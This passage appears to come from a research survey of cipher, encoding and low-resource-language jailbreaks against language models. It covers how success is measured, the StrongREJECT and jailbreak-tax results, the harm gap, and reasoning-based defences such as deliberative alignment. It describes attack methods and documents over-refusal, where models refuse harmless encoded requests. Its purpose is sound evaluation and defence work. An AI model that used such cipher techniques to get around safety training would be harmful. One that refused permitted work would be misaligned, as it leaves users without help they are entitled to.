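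To test whether the gate mattered, Frank recorded its activation on the plain version of each request and inserted it while the model processed the encoded version. Phi-4-mini then refused 58 of 120 encoded requests, compared with none without the insertion, although an automated rule identified the refusals and nobody checked them by hand. The same test on Qwen3-8B produced no refusals, but this result is weak evidence because, by the same rule, Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 requests in plain text. Phi-4-mini can also refuse without the gate. When Frank disabled it and used plain requests, the model still refused 32 of 33.

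When a model reads a cipher well, its activations can clearly show that an enciphered conversation is harmful. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to recognize harmful conversations in plain text. They then applied it to Llama-3.1-8B on text in five ciphers. The model could not read these, and the probe scored a harmful conversation above a harmless one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After they fine-tuned the model to use the ciphers, without retraining the probe, the figure rose to as much as 98.85%, close to the 99.90% for plain text.

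This shows that a model's activations for encoded text can resemble those for plaintext closely enough for the same probe to work. But the conversations given to the probe included the model's replies, so a high score does not mean the signal was there before the model began to answer. In the first-letters case, too, the signs of harm became strong only after the model had written part of its reply.

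In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) describe a model that represents the plain word internally before it has finished writing it in code. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT13, then applied the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the token they would produce if that layer were the last. In the later middle layers, this often gave the English version of the ROT13 word the model was writing. Claude 3.5 Haiku's separate letters are therefore not the only way for a model to handle disguised text. Fang and Marks warn that their training method may have favoured this outcome, because it taught the model to encode reasoning that the original version had written in English.

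Jailbreaks in readable text can fail to trigger refusal for a different reason. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) studied successful jailbreaks on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The attacks suppressed some attention heads that contribute to refusal, but other heads in the middle layers continued to signal harm. A monitor that reads the middle layers could therefore catch many of these requests, but it might miss an enciphered request that the model has not yet decoded.

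Developers need to know which of these failures they have because, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out, refusal rates look the same in both cases but the remedies are opposite. If the model represents the harm but does not act on it, developers need to repair the link to refusal. If encoding has degraded the representation itself, they need more or better safety data. The paper's researchers tried to distinguish the two failures with an internal probe, but withdrew the result because the probe did not meet their standard of evidence. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with two guard filters. Its probe could separate the two failures when ordinary letters had been swapped for other Unicode characters, but on real ciphers it did no better than a guess based on text length. The study therefore treats the cipher cases as unmeasured and does not conclude that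 the filters failed to decode them.

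## Measuring the weakness: refusal, understanding and usable answers

Studies of encoded or translated requests usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that drew at least one reply counted as an answer. This rate can depend more on how replies are counted than on the attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into the four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues had used against GPT-4, and sent them to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase, gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a judge model that rated how specific and convincing the replies were gave 2.7%.

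To see why, the researchers read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. If someone asks in Zulu for a poem about cats and the model replies "A poem about cats", keyword matching counts that as an answer.

To give a usable answer, a model has to understand the request, decide to answer it, and answer it well enough:

P(usable answer) = P(understands) × P(answers, if it understands) × P(usable, if it answers)

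Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model understands 20% of encoded requests, answers 90% of those, and gets half of its answers right. Another understands every request, answers 10%, and gets 90% of those answers right. Both give usable answers to 9% of requests. But the second model already refuses most encoded requests, while the first has almost no working safety training for encoded text and will become much more dangerous if it gets better at decoding.

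Measured success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At p = 1%, that chance is about 60% for 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B answered none of 50 requests when they asked each one once in plain English. When they repeated each request 100 times in the same words, the judge model counted at least one success for half of the requests, and keyword matching did so for all of them. Some of those replies were incoherent, and nobody had checked the judge model's accuracy on them. Still, a method that gets several attempts should be compared with the same number of plain requests.

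### Refusing harmless requests too

Counting refusals avoids the problem of judging answers, but a model that refuses 99% of encoded harmful requests may be recognizing the harm or may be refusing everything in that format. Zhang and colleagues, in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested for this by sending each model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. A harmful request about defamation, for example, had a harmless counterpart about defamation. They then calculated the harm gap:

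harm gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

They used four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and sent every request both in plain text and with look-alike letters. This encoding replaces 21 Latin characters with Cyrillic ones of the same shape. In "cat", for example, it changes the c and the a but not the t. The word looks the same on a screen, but the tokenizer splits the encoded text into about four times as many pieces. They named the encoding in a line above the encoded text.

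| Model | Harmful refused, plain → encoded | Harmless refused, plain → encoded | Harm gap, plain → encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 → 0.99 | 0.10 → 0.99 | +0.82 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.11 → 0.30 | +0.81 → +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.16 → 0.48 | +0.79 → +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 → 0.91 | 0.01 → 0.63 | +0.37 → +0.28 |

In plain text, Llama's harm gap is 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82. With look-alike letters it is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0, so Llama's refusals no longer depend on whether the request is harmful. Qwen still has a gap of 0.61, but it refuses slightly fewer of the encoded harmful requests than Llama does, so Llama would score as safer on a test with only harmful requests.

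Looking only at harmful requests would be even more misleading for Mistral, because it would suggest that encoding makes the model much safer. Mistral refuses 38% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% when they are encoded, but its refusals of harmless requests also rise, from 1% to 63%. Its harm gap shrinks slightly, which could be chance, while the drops for the other three models are too large for that.

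The encoding also hides differences in how often models refuse harmful requests. The highest and lowest refusal rates are 57 points apart in plain text but only 8 points apart with look-alike letters. Zhang and colleagues estimate that four identical models would typically differ by about 4 points, so refusal rates on the encoded harmful requests are very weak evidence of which model is better. For harmless requests, the gap grows from 15 points in plain text to 69 with look-alike letters.

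Poor reading does not explain these results. When asked to decode the harmful requests, the models succeeded on 88% to 98% of them. Three of the models decoded the harmless requests about as well. Tülu decoded 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones, but this difference is too small to account for its results.

Researchers seldom measure how often models refuse harmless requests in encoded form. Wei and colleagues used a single harmless question as a control. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform text and two benchmarks of over-refusal, and found only one that reported this rate. In that study, Handa and colleagues (2025) counted up to 40% of the encoded harmless requests as wrongly flagged, although their classifier sometimes mislabelled replies.

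Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse requests written in look-alike letters. Few people have a good reason to write that way, so refusing all such requests might affect few legitimate users, but a test with only harmful requests cannot measure that effect.

### A template that announces an encoding

Encoded requests usually come inside a template that tells the model what to do with them, so comparing them with plain requests changes both the encoding and the template. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues added a third condition that kept the line announcing an encoding but left the request unencoded. The table gives the harm gaps from this experiment, which differ slightly from those in the first because it was a separate run.

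| Model | Plain text | Template only | Template and look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 |

The template alone reduced Llama's gap from 0.83 to 0.16 and raised its refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%, even though every word was in normal letters. The template also caused most of Tülu's loss, reducing its gap from 0.80 to 0.52. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the look-alike letters caused the loss.

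Llama reacted much like Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused a safety question when the name of a weapon had spaces between its letters. In both cases the presentation seems to have triggered the refusal. But the template-only condition tells the model that readable text is encoded, so some of Llama's apparent refusals may have been confused attempts to decode it.

Without this condition, researchers could mistake an effect of the surrounding instructions for an effect of the encoding. Developers could then choose the wrong remedy, since training Llama on more look-alike letters might do little if the model is reacting to the word "encoded".

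### The Tülu 3 training stages

The four models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what training contributes. Tülu 3 allows a better test because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the model's weights after each stage of training. The three stages are, in order, instruction tuning on example responses, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Zhang and colleagues ran the same requests through all three versions.

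| | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain: harmless refused | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain: harm gap | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Encoded: harmful refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Encoded: harmless refused | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Encoded: harm gap | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.46 |

Between the first stage and the last, the harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 with look-alike letters. Nearly all the improvement came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Tülu's developers included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in the training data to reduce such refusals, and this evidently helped with encoded text too.

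A test with only harmful requests would have missed this. Refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a difference of five requests, which would have looked like either no change or a slight decline in safety.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the encoded gap stays below the plain gap throughout, by 0.35 at the start and 0.34 at the end. The ratio between them looks more favourable, because the encoded gap grew from 36% of the plain gap to 58%. Most of the plain-text gain followed preference tuning, while most of the encoded gain followed reinforcement learning. This difference in timing may not mean much, because the differences between neighbouring stages are uncertain with 100 requests of each kind.

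The researchers report that they drew a wrong conclusion before they had the plain-text results for comparison. Refusals of encoded harmless requests were falling from stage to stage, and they concluded that training was repairing the damage done by the encoding. The plain-text results showed that the model was refusing fewer harmless requests in general, so they withdrew the claim.

### A second encoding, and what counts as a refusal

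Much of this evidence rests on one encoding. Zhang and colleagues tested seven, but only two were readable and gave reliable refusal counts on more than one model. None of the four models could read Base64, for example. The second usable encoding, Unicode's bold mathematical letters, gave different results.

| Model | Harmful refused: look-alike | Harmful refused: bold | Harmless refused: look-alike | Harmless refused: bold | Harm gap: look-alike | Harm gap: bold |
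|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.09 | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.06 | +0.42 | +0.38 |

Mistral could not read the bold letters at all, so it has no meaningful gap for them. Llama's gap was small with both encodings but disappeared only with look-alike letters. The complete loss of the gap therefore depends on both the model and the encoding.

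Tülu's two gaps are almost equal but have opposite causes. With look-alike letters, it refused nearly all harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. With bold letters, it refused few harmless requests but failed to refuse most harmful ones, which is the more dangerous failure. The harm gap alone does not separate these cases, and a model that refuses nothing also has a gap of zero, so the gap is useful only alongside the two refusal rates used to calculate it.

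The refusal rates also include replies that merely repeated the request or were irrelevant to it, because the judge model was instructed to count these as refusals. When two other models relabelled a sample of 200 replies, they classed an estimated 63% and 49% of the "refusals" as echoes or irrelevant replies. Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out the echoes barely changed the gaps for look-alike letters. But the rates still combine deliberate refusals with off-topic replies, which Maddula and Bin Safi counted separately. Llama's gap of zero therefore shows that it engaged with almost none of the encoded requests, but it may not have explicitly declined 99% of them.

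The models also refused close to 100% of the encoded harmful requests, so the experiment can't show whether they stopped distinguishing harm or had no room left to refuse more. The researchers chose their checks and thresholds using the same 200 requests they report on. The gaps changed by 0.01 to 0.06 across repeated runs. The models are small, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

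Zhang and colleagues decided not to report attack success because their judge for successful jailbreaks flagged 61% to 70% of the replies to harmless plain-text requests. The judge was mostly detecting whether the model had given an answer.

### Scoring answers instead of missing refusals

By early 2024, many papers reported jailbreaks that worked nearly every time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, suspected that many of these successes were worthless. They tried to repeat Yong and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 answered 43% of harmful requests in Scots Gaelic, and found that the replies were generally vague or incoherent. Yong and colleagues had labelled their replies by hand, so the two groups may have differed mainly over how useful a reply had to be to count as a success.

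The StrongREJECT benchmark consists of 313 harmful requests and a scoring method. The researchers chose requests specific enough to have checkable answers, and ones that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After both ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

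score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal gets a final score of 0. A reply rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing gets (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. A fluent reply with no content might get 1 and 3, for a score of 0.25, whereas keyword matching would count it as a complete success.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared scores from several automatic methods with the median ratings five people gave to 1,361 replies from four models. Keyword matching overestimated the harm by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.01. The paper also ranked jailbreaks by their effectiveness against GPT-3.5 Turbo. StrongREJECT's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. The correlation for keyword matching was −0.39, meaning it tended to rank less effective jailbreaks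 higher.

Souly and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as less likely to refuse. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to answer everything, and on GPT-4o using ordinary exam questions. The models should rarely refuse in either test, so worse answers would indicate a loss of ability. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers in both tests.

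However, this correlation is partly a product of the method. The researchers used keyword matching to measure how well each jailbreak prevented refusals. A jailbreak that confuses a model would produce gibberish, which contains no refusal phrases, and would also ruin the model's exam answers. Keyword matching would credit it with preventing refusals when it had only made the model incapable. The experiments still support the simpler conclusion that many jailbreaks reduce the quality of answers.

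StrongREJECT remains one of the better automatic methods for judging whether a jailbreak succeeded. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six such methods on two sets of replies with human labels. StrongREJECT came second on both, agreeing with the labels 89.5% and 93.0% of the time. The second figure is less impressive because only 73 of the 330 replies in that set were successful jailbreaks. A method that called every reply a failure would have been right 78% of the time. All the replies were in English, so the results may not apply to translated requests.

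Other methods in common use are much worse. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that one of them, JailbreakRadar, caught almost every real success, but that only 29% of the replies it flagged were real successes, which is barely better than flagging every reply.

The choice of judge model can matter as much as the instructions it receives. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the judge model, and the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. The paper also found that small judge models using StrongREJECT's scoring often gave points to refusals. The scoring formula should make that impossible, so the judges presumably failed to recognize the refusals.

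Davis and colleagues propose showing the judge only the reply and asking it to guess what request the reply would answer. The judge then compares this guess and several similar decoys with the original request. A reply that only mentions the topic should lead to a different guess. This method shrank the range for the same attack from 82 points to 12, but it missed some real successes.

Even a good judge may accept an answer that is convincing but wrong. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) therefore has a separate category for incorrect answers, alongside refused, irrelevant, unhelpful and successful ones. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) checks facts and the order of steps, and reclassifies a substantial share of the successes in existing benchmarks as invalid. But checking instructions for a serious crime takes expertise, and researchers can hardly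 test whether the instructions work.

### The jailbreak tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided having to judge harmful answers by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They then jailbroke the models and checked whether their answers were correct.

In some experiments, the researchers used a system prompt to instruct the model not to discuss the subject. In others, they trained the model on examples of refusals. After this training, Llama 3.1 70B refused 95.5% of primary-school mathematics problems that it could normally solve. In a third type of experiment, they relied on a model's existing safety training and reworded the problems, so that a sum about apples became a sum about bombs. To check that the rewording itself did not make the problems too confusing, they also wrote versions about unicorns and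 other harmless oddities.

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

The second accuracy counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals do not affect it. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the primary-school problems. At a tax of 91%, the highest for any jailbreak, only about 8% of its answers would be right.

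That jailbreak used another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Translation reduced accuracy less, but still by more than 40% on the most difficult competition questions. Some methods barely reduced accuracy, including a system prompt that cancelled the instruction to refuse. The models had therefore kept their ability, and the other jailbreaks reduced accuracy by the way they presented the question.

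How often a jailbreak prevented refusals did not predict how much it reduced the model's accuracy (the jailbreak tax). On the problems about bombs, two methods got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, yet jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. Ranking jailbreaks by success rate alone could therefore put a method that produces wrong answers above one that produces right ones.

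Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that the tax was lower for more capable models, though they had expected that it might be. It was about as high for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters as for the versions with 8 and 70 billion. Harder mathematics did not clearly increase it.

### A smaller tax on stronger models

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about capability in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to five Claude models, using five multiple-choice biology and science tests as a harmless stand-in for dangerous questions. They tried ten ways of asking for each combination and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might.

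The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, when set to reason for as long as possible, lost an average of 7.7%, or 7.1 points. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak and then the average across all 28 jailbreaks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 → 39.1 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 92.4 → 87.3 |
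| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2 → 55.1 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 89.9 → 87.8 |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 → 32.7 | 71.9 → 63.8 | 71.9 → 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 → 37.5 | 68.5 → 64.5 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6 → 39.7 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 97.0 → 73.2 |

Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning test. Its average loss across the other four tests is about 3.5%. Even when jailbroken, it did better on every test than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

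Better decoding seems to explain much of the trend. In transcripts from three of the models, accuracy was strongly correlated with successful decoding (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Common encodings such as Base64 and Morse code barely reduced the stronger models' accuracy, but a few invented ciphers remained difficult for every model.

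This may also explain the disagreement with the 2025 study. A model that decodes a cipher perfectly recovers the whole question, but when another model rewrites the question, it can lose information that even a much stronger model cannot recover. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged, but it may not always have done so. The two comparisons of weaker and stronger models also used different families, Llama in 2025 and Claude in 2026, and mostly different jailbreaks.

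They also measured accuracy differently. Zhu and colleagues counted every question, so a refusal or an unreadable reply lowered the score. Some of Haiku's loss could therefore come from over-refusing encoded text, which Zhang and colleagues found in other small models. But the answer choices were in plain text, so a model that could not decode the question might still have picked a likely choice, and guessing alone gets 25% with four choices. The true size of Haiku's loss is uncertain because refusals inflate it while guesses reduce it, and both probably affect weaker models more. The small loss for Opus 4.6 is more certain, because its high accuracy means it probably refused or failed to decode few questions.

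Performance fell more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that mostly require knowledge. Averaged over all models, it fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues suggest that decoding competes with reasoning for the model's capacity, or that small mistakes build up over several steps. They did not test either explanation, and five benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from that of other differences, such as question length.

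The tax may be much larger for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing worked on 30 open-ended biology tasks. At first, it decoded the instructions once and then worked in plain language, which a monitor could easily read. The researchers then told it to keep working in cipher and gave it examples, but it still often went back to plain language. Across nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, its average score fell by 40%. The loss varied greatly between jailbreaks, and was 1.7% for ROT13 and 60.7% for Morse code.

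Developers sometimes write safety cases, or structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on the jailbreak tax in these arguments unless someone has measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. Their evidence comes from one company's models and harmless questions, but the advice does not depend on the tax being small everywhere. The tax was too small to offer much protection when a strong model answered single questions.

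## Stronger models, and reasoning before the answer

The strongest Claude models lose little accuracy when they answer single questions in cipher, so poor decoding no longer protects them much. Whether they are more or less exposed than earlier models depends mainly on how often they refuse the requests they decode.

### The vulnerable range

A model that cannot decode a request cannot give a useful answer to it. A stronger model may decode the request without judging whether it is harmful, and so answer something it would refuse in plain English. An even stronger model may decode the request, recognize the harm and refuse. If abilities generally develop in this order, vulnerability to encoded requests first rises and then falls as models get stronger.

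This is a hypothesis. The formula for usable answers, without its last factor for quality, shows what it assumes:

P(answers a harmful request) = P(decodes it) × [1 − P(refuses, if it decodes it)]

The table applies the formula to three models with invented numbers.

| Model | Decodes | Refuses, if it decodes | Answers harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Middling | 80% | 30% | 56% |
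| Strong | 98% | 95% | 4.9% |

The weak and strong models answer about equally few harmful requests, but the strong model does so only because it refuses so many. If it refused only 30% of the requests it decoded, as the middling model does, it would answer 69% of harmful requests and be the most exposed of the three. The hypothesis therefore holds only if refusal improves along with decoding, which better decoding does not guarantee.

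The range also depends on the transformation. The same model might refuse harmful requests in Base64, answer some in a less familiar cipher, and be unable to read a harder one. As the model improves, it may leave the range for one format and enter it for another, so a single score for "encoded requests" could stay flat while the model's behavior on individual formats changes.

### Does exposure rise with ability?

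There is good evidence that weak models are protected by their failure to understand encoded requests. The small models in Maddula's study gave almost no harmful answers to Base64 requests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted Base64 better than GPT-4 only because it could not follow the instructions.

Two studies support the next part of the hypothesis, that models become more exposed once they can decode. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues found that models better at decoding ciphers were also more likely to answer harmful requests in ciphers new to them. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) found that some newer models could learn a cipher from the prompt alone and answer harmful requests in it, while older ones produced gibberish.

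Neither result shows that better decoding necessarily makes a model less safe. The models in each study differ in safety training as well as decoding ability, and Rivasseau's success rates come from only five attempts per condition. A cleaner experiment would improve only the decoding ability of a single model and test it on matched harmful and harmless requests before and after.

He and colleagues came close to doing this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to use five ciphers, and their probe could then recognize harm in enciphered conversations. But the probe measured an internal signal of harm, which does not always lead to a refusal.

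Ordinary safety training can also remove a model's vulnerability to a particular format. Handa and colleagues think newer safety training probably includes common encodings such as Base64. This may be why the later version of GPT-4 that Yong and colleagues tested refused nearly all Base64 requests, even though it was not a reasoning model.

But users can invent new formats, so a safeguard against unfamiliar ciphers has to depend on what the request means once the model has decoded it.

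### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI developed deliberative alignment for its o-series of reasoning models, beginning with o1. It attributes many earlier safety failures to standard training, which required models to respond immediately, with no time to think about difficult cases, and to infer the safety rules from large numbers of labelled examples. Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

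The training has five steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. They give it prompts from known safety categories, each with the written rules for that category. The model writes out reasoning that refers to the rules, and then an answer.
3. A judge model, which also has the rules, scores these examples, and the developers discard the poor ones.
4. The developers delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, namely the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
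5. They continue with reinforcement learning, in which the judge model scores new replies against the rules.

Because step 4 deletes the rules, the model has to learn them. Developers could instead put the rules into every prompt, but Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that this makes prompts long and replies slow, and that the model may still overlook the relevant rule. People don't have to write the example reasoning or answers, so developers can quickly produce examples for a new rule.

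OpenAI's main illustration is the ROT13 request that o1 decoded and refused. The user asks how to take payments in a way the police cannot trace, and tells o1 to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its hidden reasoning, o1 decodes the question into English letter by letter, then checks it against the policy on illicit behaviour. It concludes that the business might be legal, but that the policy forbids helping because the user wants to avoid detection by the police. The visible reply is a one-sentence refusal.

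The cipher makes the first part of this process harder, but once o1 has written the question in English, the rest is the same as for a plain request. Having learned to decode ROT13 elsewhere, the model only has to apply a rule about illicit behaviour to an English sentence, so it needs no special rule for the cipher.

One published example cannot show how reliable the process is. The reasoning also includes a remark that the user presumably encoded the message to get around the policy, so the encoding itself is a second possible reason for the refusal. Testing whether the refusal depended on the content would require sending o1 a harmless question in the same ROT13 template.

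### Results, and the question of unfamiliar formats

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on resistance to jailbreaks, using StrongREJECT, and on over-refusal, using XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. o1 had a better combination of jailbreak resistance and low over-refusal than the other models.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, since o1 also reasons better than the other three models and its training differed in other ways. The full *Deliberative Alignment* paper describes experiments that separate the training stages. Fine-tuning on the example reasoning gave the model a strong tendency to consider the rules, and reinforcement learning then refined how it did so.

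The most informative test for encoded and translated requests is to leave them out of the safety training data and see whether the model still refuses harmful ones. If it does, developers don't have to anticipate every format. OpenAI reports that deliberative alignment generalizes strongly to safety scenarios unlike those in the training data, but its announcement gives no figures for encodings or other languages. A high refusal rate in such a test would still need to be compared with the rate for harmless requests, for the reason Zhang and colleagues gave in their work on the harm gap.

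Independent work gives some support to the general claim. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reports that ordinary refusal training leads models to rely on superficial shortcuts, and that training them to reason from guidelines makes them considerably more resistant to unfamiliar attacks. The paper also argues that models with ordinary refusal training already have enough safety knowledge. When its researchers sampled several replies to each attack and kept the best one, safety improved with the number of replies.

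That last result is weaker than it sounds. A model that refuses 10% of the time has an 88% chance of refusing at least once in 20 independent attempts, so choosing the best of many replies will make almost any model look knowledgeable. The result does show that a refusal is among the model's likely responses, so better training could make refusals more common.

As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Deliberative Alignment*, the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were essentially designed for models that do not deliberate, so developers should expect new ones aimed at the reasoning. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* paper calls it encouraging that better reasoning made a safety method more effective, but warns that this trend may not last.

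### Teaching the method to smaller models

OpenAI used its own reasoning model to write the examples. Developers of smaller models often have a stronger model (the teacher) write the reasoning, then train a weaker one (the student) on it. Pathmanathan and Huang tried this with seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion.

Larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students were not reliably safer. Small teachers seriously damaged their students' other abilities. The best student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, lost 48% to 57% of its performance on mathematics and general knowledge after training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

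The students also learned to reason about safety without becoming consistently safe. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight replies to each harmful prompt and found many cases in which a student had answered unsafely on a single attempt although more than half of its eight replies were safe. A user who can try again will often get an unsafe reply from such a model.

To find out where the unsafe replies came from, the researchers compared each trained student with the same model before training. They took the activations h of both models at the last token of a reply and measured how closely they pointed in the same direction:

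similarity = (h_trained · h_original) / (|h_trained| × |h_original|)

The similarity was higher for unsafe replies, which suggests that the student was reverting to its earlier behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang turned this into a defence by generating eight replies and keeping the one with the lowest similarity. The table shows the average effect of three ways of choosing among the replies.

| Reply chosen | Attack success, DAN | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT |
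|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% |
| Least similar to the original model | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% |
| Most confident | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% |

Choosing the most confident reply, which often helps in mathematics, made the students much less safe. Choosing the least similar reply improved safety but reduced performance by 7.6% on the mathematics test and 11.4% on the knowledge test. It also requires eight replies for every prompt and access to both models' activations.

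None of the three tests specifically covers encodings or translation, so the results are relevant to those only through the general finding that old behaviour can survive safety reasoning. The results may also be somewhat inflated, because the same guard model, Llama Guard, filtered the training examples, supplied the reward during reinforcement learning and judged the final replies. The student models could have learned to satisfy Llama Guard in particular.

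Jin, Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, raise the related concern that open models typically lack the advanced reasoning that OpenAI's method relies on, so a long, precise rulebook is of limited use to them. The paper's alternative adds worked cases to the rules, as a lawyer consults earlier judgments as well as the statute.

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to make three small open models safer outside English by training them on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, without the reasoning behind those refusals. The models became less safe. The missing reasoning may be the cause, since a refusal alone does not show which rule applied, but this one result is not enough to establish that.

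### Why readable text helps

Frank's results for Phi-4-mini suggest why it helps a model to write out the decoded request. The signal of harm in an enciphered request rose too late in the network to affect the layer that helps start a refusal, and information from a late layer cannot reach an earlier one within the same forward pass. But when the model writes the decoded words, they become input for the next pass and go through every layer, so the middle layers can process them early enough to help start a refusal.

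A reasoning model also doesn't have to both decode a request and judge it within the limited steps of a single pass. In the first-letters case, Claude 3.5 Haiku connected the weapon with the request for instructions only after it had written both in its reply. A reasoning model can make that connection in its hidden reasoning, before the user receives anything.

The most direct evidence from current models comes from Rivasseau, who observed that models with reasoning switched on decoded enciphered requests into plain English, and that their safety training then held. The same models had answered some of these requests without reasoning, so differences in size or training cannot explain the change. But Rivasseau reports the observation as a reason for the design of the experiments and gives no refusal rates with reasoning on. The observation supports the last part of the vulnerable-range hypothesis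 but does not show how complete the protection is.

It also means that a setting can change a model's place in the range. Many developers let customers turn reasoning off to save time and money. The model can then still decode a good deal, but it has less opportunity to judge what it decodes. Rivasseau suggests making reasoning mandatory but acknowledges that some customers may not be able to afford it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, returns an error when a customer tries to disable reasoning. According to Rivasseau, it is the company's first model to do so.

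### When reasoning may not help

A model gets this benefit only if it writes the plaintext down, which stronger models have less need to do. If a model can read Base64 as easily as English, it may go straight to planning an answer. This could be harmless, since the model may also recognize harmful requests in Base64. But the Arabizi results show that models can understand much of a request and still not refuse it. Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI describes it, does not require the model to restate an encoded request before judging it.

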